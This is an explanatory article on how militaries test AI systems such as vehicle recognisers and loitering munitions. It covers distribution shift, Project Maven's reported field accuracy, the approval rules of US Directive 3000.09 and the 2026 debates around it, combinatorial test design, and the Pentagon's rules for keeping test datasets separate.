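# How militaries test AI systems for field conditions, and what a rival can learn from or verify about the testing

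## Why a military AI system can pass its tests and fail in the field

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find vehicles in drone footage, to merge reports from many sensors on one map and, increasingly, to guide drones and boats that act without an operator. Before a force relies on such a system, it wants evidence from test and evaluation, in which testers run the system under planned conditions and judge from the results whether it is fit for use. The weather, country or enemy that the system later meets may differ from the conditions the testers chose, so a system can do well in an honest and competent test and badly in the field.

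The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) divides testing by stage. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and check the design against its requirements. In operational testing, which comes closer to use, soldiers rather than the maker's engineers operate the system under realistic conditions, and testers assess whether it works for its mission. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the department's rulebook for operational tests of AI, covers suitability and survivability as well as effectiveness. A system that finds every tank may still fail because a crew cannot keep it running or an enemy can disable it.

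Verification and validation happen at both stages. Verification checks that engineers built the system as specified; validation checks that the specification serves the intended use. A camera system specified for clear daylight can pass verification in full and still fail validation, if the brigade that will carry it fights at night. (Machine-learning developers also speak of "validation data", meaning examples they set aside for tuning a model during development. That is a different use of the word.)

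Engineers applied these terms to radars and missiles long before AI. With conventional software, they could at least read the rules a programmer had written. A machine-learning model has no such rules to read, because its developers train it by running thousands of labelled examples through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. According to the manual, such models commonly have "high but difficult-to-anticipate dependencies" on the equipment around them and on operating conditions. Operating conditions are the places, weather, targets, sensors, users and enemy actions for which a force approves a system.

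*Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for the Pentagon, describes the standard way to measure a machine-learning model's performance. The error rate on the training examples is misleadingly low, because the developers tuned the model on those examples and it may have done little more than memorise them. Evaluators therefore test the model on examples withheld from training and use the error rate on these to estimate how it would perform on everything it could meet. The estimate is reliable only if the withheld examples come from the same distribution as the inputs in the field, which means the same kinds of scene in the same proportions. Brown and colleagues point out that the true distribution is often unknown in contested settings. A difference between the data or conditions in use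 and those of training and testing is called distribution shift.

### An invented vehicle recogniser

In this invented example, an AI system that looks for vehicles in drone images detects 95% of them in desert, 75% in woodland and 40% in snow. Its testers have many desert images, some woodland images and no snow images. The force then deploys the system in the north, where there is snow.

| Terrain | Vehicles detected | Share of the test | Share of field use |
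|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 95% | 80% | 10% |
| Woodland | 75% | 20% | 40% |
| Snow | 40% | 0% | 50% |
| Overall score | | 91% | 59.5% |

Each overall score is an average of the detection rates, weighted by how often each terrain occurs:

- Test: 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 75% = 91%
- Field: 0.10 × 95% + 0.40 × 75% + 0.50 × 40% = 59.5%

Between those two lines, the weights changed, and half the total weight moved to a terrain that the test left out. The recogniser stayed the same, and nobody misreported anything.

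Testing on ten times as many desert images would have narrowed the error margin around 91% without showing how the system performs in snow. Brown and colleagues distinguish between a test set that is too small, which makes the estimate vary between samples, and one with too little variety, which biases the estimate in an unpredictable direction. They also advise evaluators to score different conditions separately, even when it is uncertain how likely each one is. A commander heading north would then have seen 75% for woodland and no score for snow, which is much more useful than 91%.

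Figures for at least one real system look similar. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and it has since become a targeting platform that US commands around the world use. According to Bloomberg figures relayed by the Kyiv Independent, soldiers identified a tank correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, and Maven's accuracy dropped to 30% in snow. These figures are for an earlier version of Maven. They don't include the soldiers' accuracy in snow, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop is due to a weakness in the software and how much is due to snow making tanks harder for anyone to identify.

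### Three kinds of distribution shift

Write x for an input, such as an image, and y for the right answer, such as "tank". The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of each pairing of input and answer, and it splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability that y is the right answer, given the input x. The 2023 thesis *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* sorts shifts by which of these factors changes.

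Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(x), while P(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Other causes it lists include blurred cameras, more fog than the designers planned for, and data sets that leave out scenes too dangerous or expensive to collect. The invented recogniser suffers from covariate shift because a truck in snow is still a truck, so the right answers haven't changed. The recogniser can still get them wrong because training only approximates P(y | x), and the approximation tends to be close where the developers had many images and poor where they had few.

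Label shift is a change in how often each kind of object appears, P(y), while what each kind looks like, P(x | y), stays the same. Suppose a model correctly labels 90% of tanks and mislabels 5% of trucks as tanks. On a test range with 500 tanks and 500 trucks, it labels 475 objects as tanks, and 450 of them (about 95%) are tanks. Behind the front, among 20 tanks and 980 trucks, it labels 67 objects as tanks, but only 18 of them (about 27%) are, so an operator who learned to trust the label on the range would now be wrong most of the time.

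Label shift can also lower overall accuracy when most of the cases in use belong to a class that the model handles badly, as *Combine and Conquer* (2024) describes. Hodge and colleagues count the arrival of an entirely new class as label shift too; a military example is an enemy vehicle for which the model has no label. Testers can also create label shift on purpose. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026), researchers raised the share of malicious programs in a test of malware detectors to 80% to imitate a high-threat environment, and a military tester could do the same with the share of tanks.

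Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so the same input now calls for a different answer. Suppose developers labelled every T-72, a Soviet-designed tank, as hostile. If the force then fights beside an ally that also uses T-72s, an identical picture may show a friendly tank. Neither a sharper camera nor more of the old data would help, because the old labels now cause the error.

The repair depends on which of these changes has happened. If only the mix of known objects has changed, testers can recalculate the score from existing results, provided they know the new mix. If snow has changed how the objects look, testers need new images. If an ally now uses the same type of tank as the enemy, they can keep the old images but need to relabel them.

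### Why the gap is wide in war

Civilian developers also face distribution shift, but a carmaker can easily film the roads its cars will use. Images of enemy equipment, which may be hidden, are much harder to get. Training a single Maven algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. When the Maven team tried to build an algorithm for hunting submarines, it found that the US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission. The team obtained such data after some resistance from the navy, and added hundreds of thousands of inputs from port cameras, infrared systems, buoys and other sources. Scarce data can also make test results unreliable. Brown and colleagues warn that when data are expensive, developers may be tempted to train on everything they have,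 and a score on images already used in training comes out too high.

Performance can also differ between theatres. *Point, click, destroy* retells Manson's account that Maven's models had success rates of 70% in Afghanistan and 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The review does not define "success". These figures and the snow figure both come from Bloomberg or from Manson, who reports for it, so neither independently confirms the other. Both fit what the theory of covariate shift predicts.

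Ukraine is the best-documented case. Soon after Russia's invasion in February 2022, a US targeting cell began using Maven to help the Ukrainians. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the AI "wasn't adapted to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks", so both the inputs and the mix of objects had changed. The Americans gathered more satellite images, including images of the Russian column outside Kyiv, and had the algorithms retrained overnight. By May the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine, and on its busiest day it passed on 267, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026). So a force with fresh images and engineers on call can close part of the gap quickly. But the number of targets passed on doesn't measure accuracy, and long after the deployment Maven still produced ten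 false detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Retraining also makes the old test scores out of date, because they were measured on the earlier model.

Armies know that terrain can affect how well an AI system works. The US Army trains its aided target recognition software on images from a range of environments, according to ExecutiveGov's October 2026 news report *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*. The Army next plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground, in the Arizona desert. A good result there would mostly show that the software works in desert.

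Sensors differ between platforms, and a model trained on images from one camera may do worse on another. Hodge and colleagues note that even a new camera angle can show objects in orientations that were missing from the training data. The Maven team tried to adapt algorithms used to search satellite imagery to run aboard drones, and showed that they could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson says in the interview that automatic target recognition "has not been successful on these drones". She attributes much of this to late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the work of fitting AI to many different drones, so the episode is only weak evidence about the sensors themselves.

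An average score over past conditions is also a poor guide to performance against an enemy, who can deliberately choose conditions in which the system does badly. If an opponent learned the invented recogniser's weaknesses, it would keep its vehicles among trees and wait for winter. The field score would then fall from 59.5% towards 40%, the lowest of the three detection rates, and fall further once the opponent added nets and decoys.

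Much of the military use of AI is also secret. Maven's budget is classified, and the project has for years been exempt from journalists' requests under the US Freedom of Information Act, as Kraus reports. This secrecy keeps outsiders from checking how Maven performs. It may also hurt developers, since an engineer without the right clearance cannot see the field images on which a model failed.

### Reliability and robustness

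*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump issued on 5 June 2026, distinguishes between reliability and robustness. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, "under given conditions". Robustness is the ability to keep up a level of performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The memorandum calls for both in every AI technology that US national security agencies adopt.

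Suppose the invented recogniser is required to detect 90% of vehicles. It is reliable in desert, where it detects 95%, but it is not robust in any ordinary sense, because its detection rate in snow is less than half that. The definition doesn't set a level of performance that a system has to maintain, so someone must decide how far performance may fall. Brown and colleagues ask for "graceful degradation", a gradual decline as inputs grow less like the training data. They distinguish this from generalisation, by which they mean good performance on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. The recogniser's 91% in the test is evidence that it generalises in this sense, but not that it is robust.

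Of the two, reliability is also much easier to test, because the list of given conditions is finite. The conditions outside the intended ones are unlimited, so testers have to pick a few and defend the choice. The memorandum gave the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standardised test methods for review. It also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

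Whether a failure is one of robustness or of reliability depends on the conditions the force recorded when it approved the system. If it approved the recogniser only for desert and woodland, the poor performance in snow is a lack of robustness, and the first question is why anyone used it there. If it approved the recogniser for all terrain because of the 91% result, the same missed vehicles are a failure of reliability, and the test and whoever accepted it are at fault.

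## Finding out which approvals a weapon needs under US Directive 3000.09

In the United States, who has to accept a weapon's test results depends partly on how much the weapon does by itself. If it can pick its own targets, three top Pentagon officials may have to approve it, once before full development starts and again before troops get it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets the rules for this senior review and replaced a 2012 version. A programme office, the team that develops and buys a weapon, has to work out early whether the directive covers its system and whether the system needs the review.

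The rules may soon change, or may already have changed out of public view. In June 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. No new text had come to light by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest the public can read. Congress may know more, because the Pentagon must tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

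### What the directive covers

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons throughout their lives, from design and testing to use in combat. It applies to non-lethal weapons as well as lethal ones. It does not apply to:

- cyber capabilities
- unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone without weapons
- unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example with a laser or a wire
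- mines and unexploded ordnance
- autonomous systems that are not weapons

An image recogniser on an unarmed drone is therefore outside the directive, even if it performs badly in snow. The directive would apply to the same recogniser in a munition that dives at whatever it recognises. Project Maven is probably outside the directive too, because it suggests targets and other systems carry out the strike. Other Pentagon testing rules, including the manual on operational tests of AI, can still apply to such software.

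### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Some are operator-supervised, which means a person can step in and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. These still count as autonomous because they can attack without that person's consent.

A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself in at the end. So it can contain as much machine learning as an autonomous weapon, as long as the operator still chooses the targets. The category even includes "fire and forget" missiles that start looking for their target after launch, provided the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the selected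 targets are in view when the missile's seeker switches on.

The operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. The Department of Defense defines this as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes types of target, such as one model of tank. An operator who sends a missile against the six tanks on the northern road is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator sends it to attack any T-72 in the valley, the weapon is autonomous, even though a person chose the valley and the model of tank.

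The 2023 directive added a definition of "target group". Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, calls this the most significant clarification in the directive and writes that the undefined term had caused considerable confusion (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023).

### Who has to approve the weapon

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior review, provided that they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. Three kinds of autonomous weapon are exempt as well:

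- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed ship or vehicle against urgent or massed attacks, and that fire only at materiel, the military term for equipment as opposed to people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones or uncrewed vessels on operations, again only against materiel
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of jamming

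The 2023 version of the directive widened the exemptions for defensive weapons. Scharre explains that the 2012 version exempted such a weapon only if people beside it could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version dropped that requirement, so the operator's ability to stop the weapon may now depend on a data link. An enemy can jam that link, so testers need to find out what the weapon does when the link fails. Scharre adds that the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is not limited to urgent or massed attacks, as the other defensive exemptions are.

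A weapon that is exempt from review still has to be tested, because the directive's testing rules apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the Pentagon buys it. The directive also requires the Pentagon's acquisition chief to make sure programme offices document why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. Under the 2012 version, according to Scharre, a weapon could move through the acquisition process without anyone having to consider whether it needed review.

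All other autonomous weapons need senior review twice. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. Before formal development, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them; before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment does. All three officials have to approve. (The Congressional Research Service describes the review as covering semi-autonomous weapons too, which is looser than the directive's own text.)

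Formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B for major programmes, and after the preliminary design review for others. Fielding means operational use, regardless of how the Pentagon acquired the weapon. A prototype counts as fielded if a unit takes it to war, but not if the unit tries it out in an exercise. An office unsure whether its weapon needs review can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, an advisory body that includes lawyers, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), the Joint Staff and the operational test office.

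The reviewers have to verify different things about testing at each point:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Plans exist to establish reliability, effectiveness and suitability under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests assess performance, capability, reliability, effectiveness and suitability under such conditions |
| Strictness | The planned standard matches the possible harm from an unintended attack or from outsiders interfering with the system | The assessment matches the same possible harm |
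| Correction of faults | No separate check | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour |
| Human control | The design allows for appropriate human judgement | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, doctrine and training allow for it |
| After fielding | No separate check | The programme has a monitoring regime in place |

At the first review there is often little to test, so the officials judge a plan. That plan largely determines what evidence will exist later. If it contains no trials in snow, the officials who decide on fielding will probably have no results from snow.

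The check on performance before fielding is also weaker than it looks because, read literally, it requires tests to "assess" how well the weapon performs but sets no pass mark. The wording is firmer for reprogramming and human control, where it requires a demonstration.

In each review, the officials check the weapon's testing, its cybersecurity, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and its legal review. Their approval covers the weapon as they reviewed it, so a substantial change to its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures can require a new approval.

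### How much confidence is sufficient

Every weapon under the directive, whether or not it needs senior review, must go through verification and validation and realistic developmental and operational tests. Together with training and doctrine, these must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". They must give the same confidence that the weapon is robust enough to minimise failures, and that it will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or seek the operator's input.

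An adaptive adversary changes its behaviour once it sees how a weapon works, so a test against vehicles parked in open desert would not meet this standard. Testers don't have to prepare for countermeasures that no real enemy could carry out, but someone has to judge which ones those are.

The 2012 directive used "ensure" where the 2023 one uses "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls "a softer requirement". It is softer, but the old wording required something that tests cannot deliver, since no finite number of trials can rule out a failure in untried conditions. An approver is better off with a programme office that reports its remaining doubts than with one that claims certainty. The change is incomplete, because the directive's section on testing still begins with the aim to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. A programme's critics and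 its defenders can therefore both cite the directive in support.

A measurable standard would specify the failure rate that the force will accept and how sure testers must be that the weapon stays below it. For example, testers might have to be 95% sure that fewer than 1 in 200 attacks hits something the operator did not intend. The directive sets neither number. It does tie the strictness of testing to the possible consequences, so a weapon for use near a town should face a harder test than one for the open sea. But two programme offices with identical results could still disagree about whether they can be confident enough in the weapon.

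The Department of Defense assigned the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Scharre expected this to help settle how safe an autonomous weapon needs to be before officials approve it.

### What counts as a failure

The directive's definition of failure includes human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations, as well as malfunctions and coding errors. A programme office must therefore count a wrong attack as a failure even if an enemy decoy or unexpected snow caused it.

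In 2023 the Pentagon added a sentence to the definition, under which minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. As Scharre notes, the Pentagon does not expect zero failures. The directive does not specify what level is acceptable.

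Suppose a munition has two settings. On the strict setting, it attacks 40 of every 100 tanks it flies over and 1 of every 1,000 trucks. On the loose setting, it attacks 80 of every 100 tanks and 10 of every 1,000 trucks. If the strict setting hits too few tanks for the mission and the officials find the loose setting's rate of attacks on trucks acceptable, the directive does not require the force to use the strict one.

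A detection rate also doesn't measure the directive's main concern, the risk of unintended engagements. If the invented recogniser detects 40% of tanks in snow, a weapon that relies on it would be less effective, but overlooking a tank is not an unintended engagement. To measure that risk, testers have to count attacks on trucks, buses and friendly tanks.

### The AI ethical principles

If a weapon uses AI, its design and use also have to follow five principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020:

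- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant personnel understand the technology, and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: the AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
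- Governable: the department can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The "reliable" principle matters most for testing, but the tests cover only a system's defined uses. A programme office can therefore make the principle easier to satisfy by defining those uses narrowly. If the force defines a recogniser as a tool for deserts in daylight, it can call the recogniser reliable without testing it at night. The principle works well if commanders respect the definition, but the tests provide no evidence of how the recogniser performs if they don't. The June 2026 memorandum goes further by also calling for robustness outside intended operating conditions.

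### An invented loitering munition

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. A hypothetical one can fly for 40 minutes and carries a warhead, a camera and the vehicle recogniser. It has two modes. In "confirm" mode, it sends pictures to an operator and attacks only the tank the operator picks. In "hunt" mode, the operator marks a square on a map and sets a time limit. The munition then attacks any tank it recognises inside the square, even if it has lost the radio link.

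The directive includes a flow chart of four questions for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. If the answer to any of them is yes, the programme follows the ordinary acquisition rules.

1. Does an earlier senior approval cover the weapon, or does the force intend to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon? No. The munition is new, and the force means to use hunt mode, in which the operator selects a type of target and an area instead of a specific group.
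2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends crewed platforms or staffed installations against urgent or massed attacks, and fires only at materiel? No. It flies out to attack tanks, and nobody can supervise it once the link is gone.
3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends drones or uncrewed vessels, and fires only at materiel? No, for the same reasons.
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel? No, it has a warhead.

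The munition therefore needs senior review. Before formal development, the programme office would have to show that the munition is designed to stay inside the square and the time limit, and to break off or ask the operator if it can't. It would also have to explain how the design accounts for the risk to tractors and buses, and present its test plan. Before fielding, the office would return for a second review with test results. The programme stops if officials refuse approval at either point.

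If the office removes hunt mode, an operator selects every target, while the airframe, camera, warhead and recogniser stay the same. The answer to the first question becomes yes, so the munition no longer needs senior review. It must still be tested, but the three officials never look at the results.

The reason for the lighter treatment is that an operator who looks at each target can catch the recogniser's mistakes. Testers need to measure how many the operator catches. Someone who sees a blurred shape labelled "tank" and has a few seconds to decide may trust the label. If most of the vehicles in the area are trucks, many of the "tank" labels will be wrong.

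It is less clear whether a weapon needs review if engineers leave hunt mode in the software but lock it. Scharre reads the 2023 text as requiring review for any weapon with an autonomous mode. But the exemption depends on whether the weapon has a mode in which it is "intended" to function autonomously, so a programme office could argue that a locked mode does not count. The directive does require combatant commanders, who lead US forces in a region or a field such as special operations, to get specific approval before they modify an exempt weapon or use it in a way that goes beyond its exemption.

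Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius 600 and 700, two drones made by the US company Anduril. They can recognise and track targets, and by some accounts could carry out a whole attack alone. Anduril has marketed them with an operator who supervises and can intervene, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. Under the directive, the drones would count as semi-autonomous when operated that way, even if they could carry out an attack alone.

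### Waivers for urgent need

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The 2023 version of the directive changed the "and" in the 2012 list of officials who could request a waiver to "or". Scharre concludes that any one of them can now request it without the others' agreement. He describes the waiver as an escape clause from the entire approval process.

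As worded, the waiver covers the approvals and the checks that go with them, but not the separate section on testing. If a war began while the invented munition was still in trials, a waiver would let the force field it without the three officials' approval, but the programme would still have to complete the tests. In practice, though, the officials who would have asked for the results before fielding would no longer be reviewing the weapon. The Congressional Research Service reports that a law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

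### The 2026 dispute over definitions

The order to update the directive revived an argument about which weapons it should treat as autonomous. Part of it concerns target groups. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected. They could count as semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, or as having become autonomous in mid-flight because the tanks scattered.

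Just Security recommends that the Pentagon keep its categories but clarify such cases. It treats the exclusion of broad targets, such as "any armored vehicle", as only implied by the directive, but the glossary explicitly states that a general class of targets is not a specific group. The actual gap is narrower and concerns groups that change after launch. Testers can work on it without waiting for a new definition, by including formations that scatter and recording which vehicles the drones attack.

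In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose a larger change. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets. They expect that command software, which merges sensor data and assigns targets to drones, will soon do this without an operator. The decision to strike would then come from the software, even if each drone only went where the software sent it. They would therefore extend the definition to any agent that can select and engage targets once activated, whether it is in a munition or in the software that commands one.

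This follows the logic of the existing definition, and it would close a gap in testing. At present, testers could establish that every drone hits its assigned target, but the directive would not require anyone to test whether the software assigned the right one. Bondar and Mande also write that the directive should cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. The narrower rule is better, because this much wider one could cover software that only advises people, and three senior officials could hardly review all of it.

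Even specialists use the terms inconsistently. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, and that Russia has come closest with its "fully autonomous" V2U. Later in the paper, they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

The directive requires weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that the Pentagon kept in 2023 and has never clearly defined. According to the Congressional Research Service, a person can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not have to control it by hand. The service also states that, contrary to several news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

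Pentagon officials have described the policy differently. In June 2026, one said that the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. "In the loop" usually means that a person selects each target. The directive does not require this, though it could still be true of current practice. Another official said that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to the same report. In the new doctrine, it envisages AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, and accepts that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

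In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the existing review process a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft also defines part of what human judgement involves by requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon record how it selected its targets. The operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds in 2026, would be responsible for ensuring that weapons work against adaptive adversaries.

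Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, was not very worried about another revision. He told NOTUS that his team had written the text to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. He still thought a law that puts people at the centre of decisions about force would be useful. Senator Ruben Gallego was more worried that the Pentagon would rush into a policy without thinking through its consequences.

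The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to build uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November 2026 set 1 October 2027 as the target date for the command to begin operating. The 2023 directive applies to all combatant commands, so unless a new version changes that, the new command's weapons will need the same approvals as everyone else's.

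## Stating the operating conditions and building the test data

Directive 3000.09 requires tests under realistic conditions, but each programme has to work out what those conditions are. Testers start from the intended use, such as finding enemy vehicles from a small drone in a northern winter, and list the conditions it involves, including terrain, weather and light. They then need data for these conditions, which for an image recogniser means labelled pictures. If they leave a condition off the list, the test data will probably lack it too, and nobody will be able to tell from the score.

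### From an intended use to a list of conditions

The list of operating conditions for an aircraft is fairly short. Engineers specify ranges of altitude and speed and the permitted weather, and the aircraft's behaviour mostly changes smoothly within those limits. They also know where it doesn't, such as near the speed of sound. Machine learning has no comparable theory, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises government test teams. A small change in the input can change the output sharply, so a model's failures may be scattered throughout its operating range instead of lying at the edges.

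Testers therefore list the factors that might affect the model and divide each into a few levels. They need help from people such as drone crews, who know how high they fly, and intelligence analysts, who know which vehicles the enemy drives. In the guidebook, the department wants future users fully involved while developers are still preparing the data, because a mismatch with the real environment is expensive to fix later.

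A list for the invented vehicle recogniser might look like this:

| Factor | Four levels |
|---|---|
| Terrain | Desert, woodland, snow, town |
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog, falling snow |
| Light | Noon, dusk, moonlight, darkness |
| Camera angle | 20°, 45°, 70°, straight down |
| Vehicle | Tank, armoured carrier, truck, bus |
| Concealment | None, branches, netting, decoys nearby |

Every entry in the table is a judgement. "Woodland" covers bare birches as well as dense spruce, and the four camera angles leave gaps between them. The table also omits a dirty lens, one of the guidebook's examples of a change that can make a model less effective.

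### Combinatorial coverage

Six factors with four levels each have 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, far too many to fly. Combinatorial testing reduces the number of trials by requiring only that every combination of levels for any few factors, often two, appears in at least one trial. The Department of Defense recommends it, among other methods, in Manual 5000.101, its rulebook for operational tests of AI.

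A smaller case shows how this works. Three factors with two levels each have eight combinations, but four trials are enough to cover every pair of settings:

| Trial | Terrain | Light | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woodland | Day | Clear |
| 2 | Woodland | Night | Fog |
| 3 | Snow | Day | Fog |
| 4 | Snow | Night | Clear |

Any two columns together contain all four possible pairs. For example, snow occurs once by day and once by night, and once in fog and once in clear weather. There are 12 pairs in total, and each trial covers three.

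The same count for the full list goes as follows:

- There are 15 ways to choose two of the six factors.
- Each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of settings, which makes 15 × 16 = 240 pairs.
- One trial covers 15 pairs, so no plan can have fewer than 240 ÷ 15 = 16 trials.

Sixteen trials can cover every pair of settings exactly once for up to five factors with four levels each, but not for six. For six factors, computer searches can find plans with about 20 trials, so testers can test every pair while flying about 0.5% of the possible combinations.

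Pairwise coverage can miss failures that occur only when three or more conditions combine. In the small example, snow, night and fog never occur together, so a recogniser that works under any two of them but fails under all three would pass all four trials. The full list has 20 ways to choose three factors and 64 settings for each, or 1,280 three-way combinations. Twenty trials can cover at most 400 of these, which leaves more than two-thirds untested. A plan with 64 trials could cover them all, but it would still miss most combinations of four or more factors.

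The plan also tests each pair only 1.25 times on average over 20 trials, and one detected truck in fog is weak evidence of how often the recogniser detects trucks in fog. The plan does not reflect how common each condition is, so its average score does not predict performance in the field.

In its guidebook, the Department of Defense raises the more basic objection that conventional test designs assume a system behaves predictably between the tested points, and many machine-learning models don't. It warns that covering arrays, the technical name for plans like the one above, may not capture the full range of such a model's behaviour. It recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. To find the worst case, testers can use each result to choose the next trial. If the recogniser misses a truck under netting at dusk, they vary the light and the angle around that point until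 they know how far the failure extends. Automated tools can run such searches, but they need a simulation already accredited for the purpose.

Pairwise coverage is still a useful minimum. It quickly reveals when a test plan includes no snow at night, but it cannot establish that the recogniser is robust in those conditions.

### The four datasets

Manual 5000.101 took effect on 9 December 2024. In it, the Department of Defense requires a data plan for AI systems, with four datasets for different purposes. (The manual concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples and excludes generative AI.)

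| Dataset | Purpose | Who can see it | Source of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers train the model | Developers and testers | Real data, synthetic data or both |
| Validation | Developers check the model's learning and tune its settings | Developers and testers | Same population as the training data |
| Test | Developers and testers assess the trained model | Developers and testers | May be the same population again |
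| Independent test | Testers assess operational performance | Testers, not developers | Existing military scenarios, with familiar and unfamiliar examples |

Testers need access to the training data to tell which examples would be unfamiliar to the model, but developers are not allowed to see the independent test dataset. The programme manager and the test organisations appoint a "trusted agent" to help maintain the test data, and the test organisations withhold the data they need for their own evaluation. Under one paragraph of the manual, they must withhold "the test datasets", but under another, developers and testers share the ordinary test dataset. These rules are consistent only if the withheld data are the independent test dataset.

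Withholding the test data matters even when nobody cheats. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each of which is really 80% accurate, and scores them all on the same 100 pictures. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will typically score about 87% by luck. The developer keeps that version and reports 87% in good faith, but its expected score on pictures not used to choose it is still 80%.

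The independent test dataset can become less useful in the same way. If the developer adjusts the model after each reported score and testers keep reusing the same pictures, the developer gradually learns which changes raise the score on those pictures. Adding new examples slows this down, and the manual provides for the dataset to grow over time.

The manual also forbids the independent test dataset from sharing any example with the other three. Taken literally, this is a weak safeguard for video. Neighbouring frames from a drone count as different examples but look almost the same, so a model could be trained on one and tested on the other. Testers can avoid this by splitting the data by flight or location instead of by frame.

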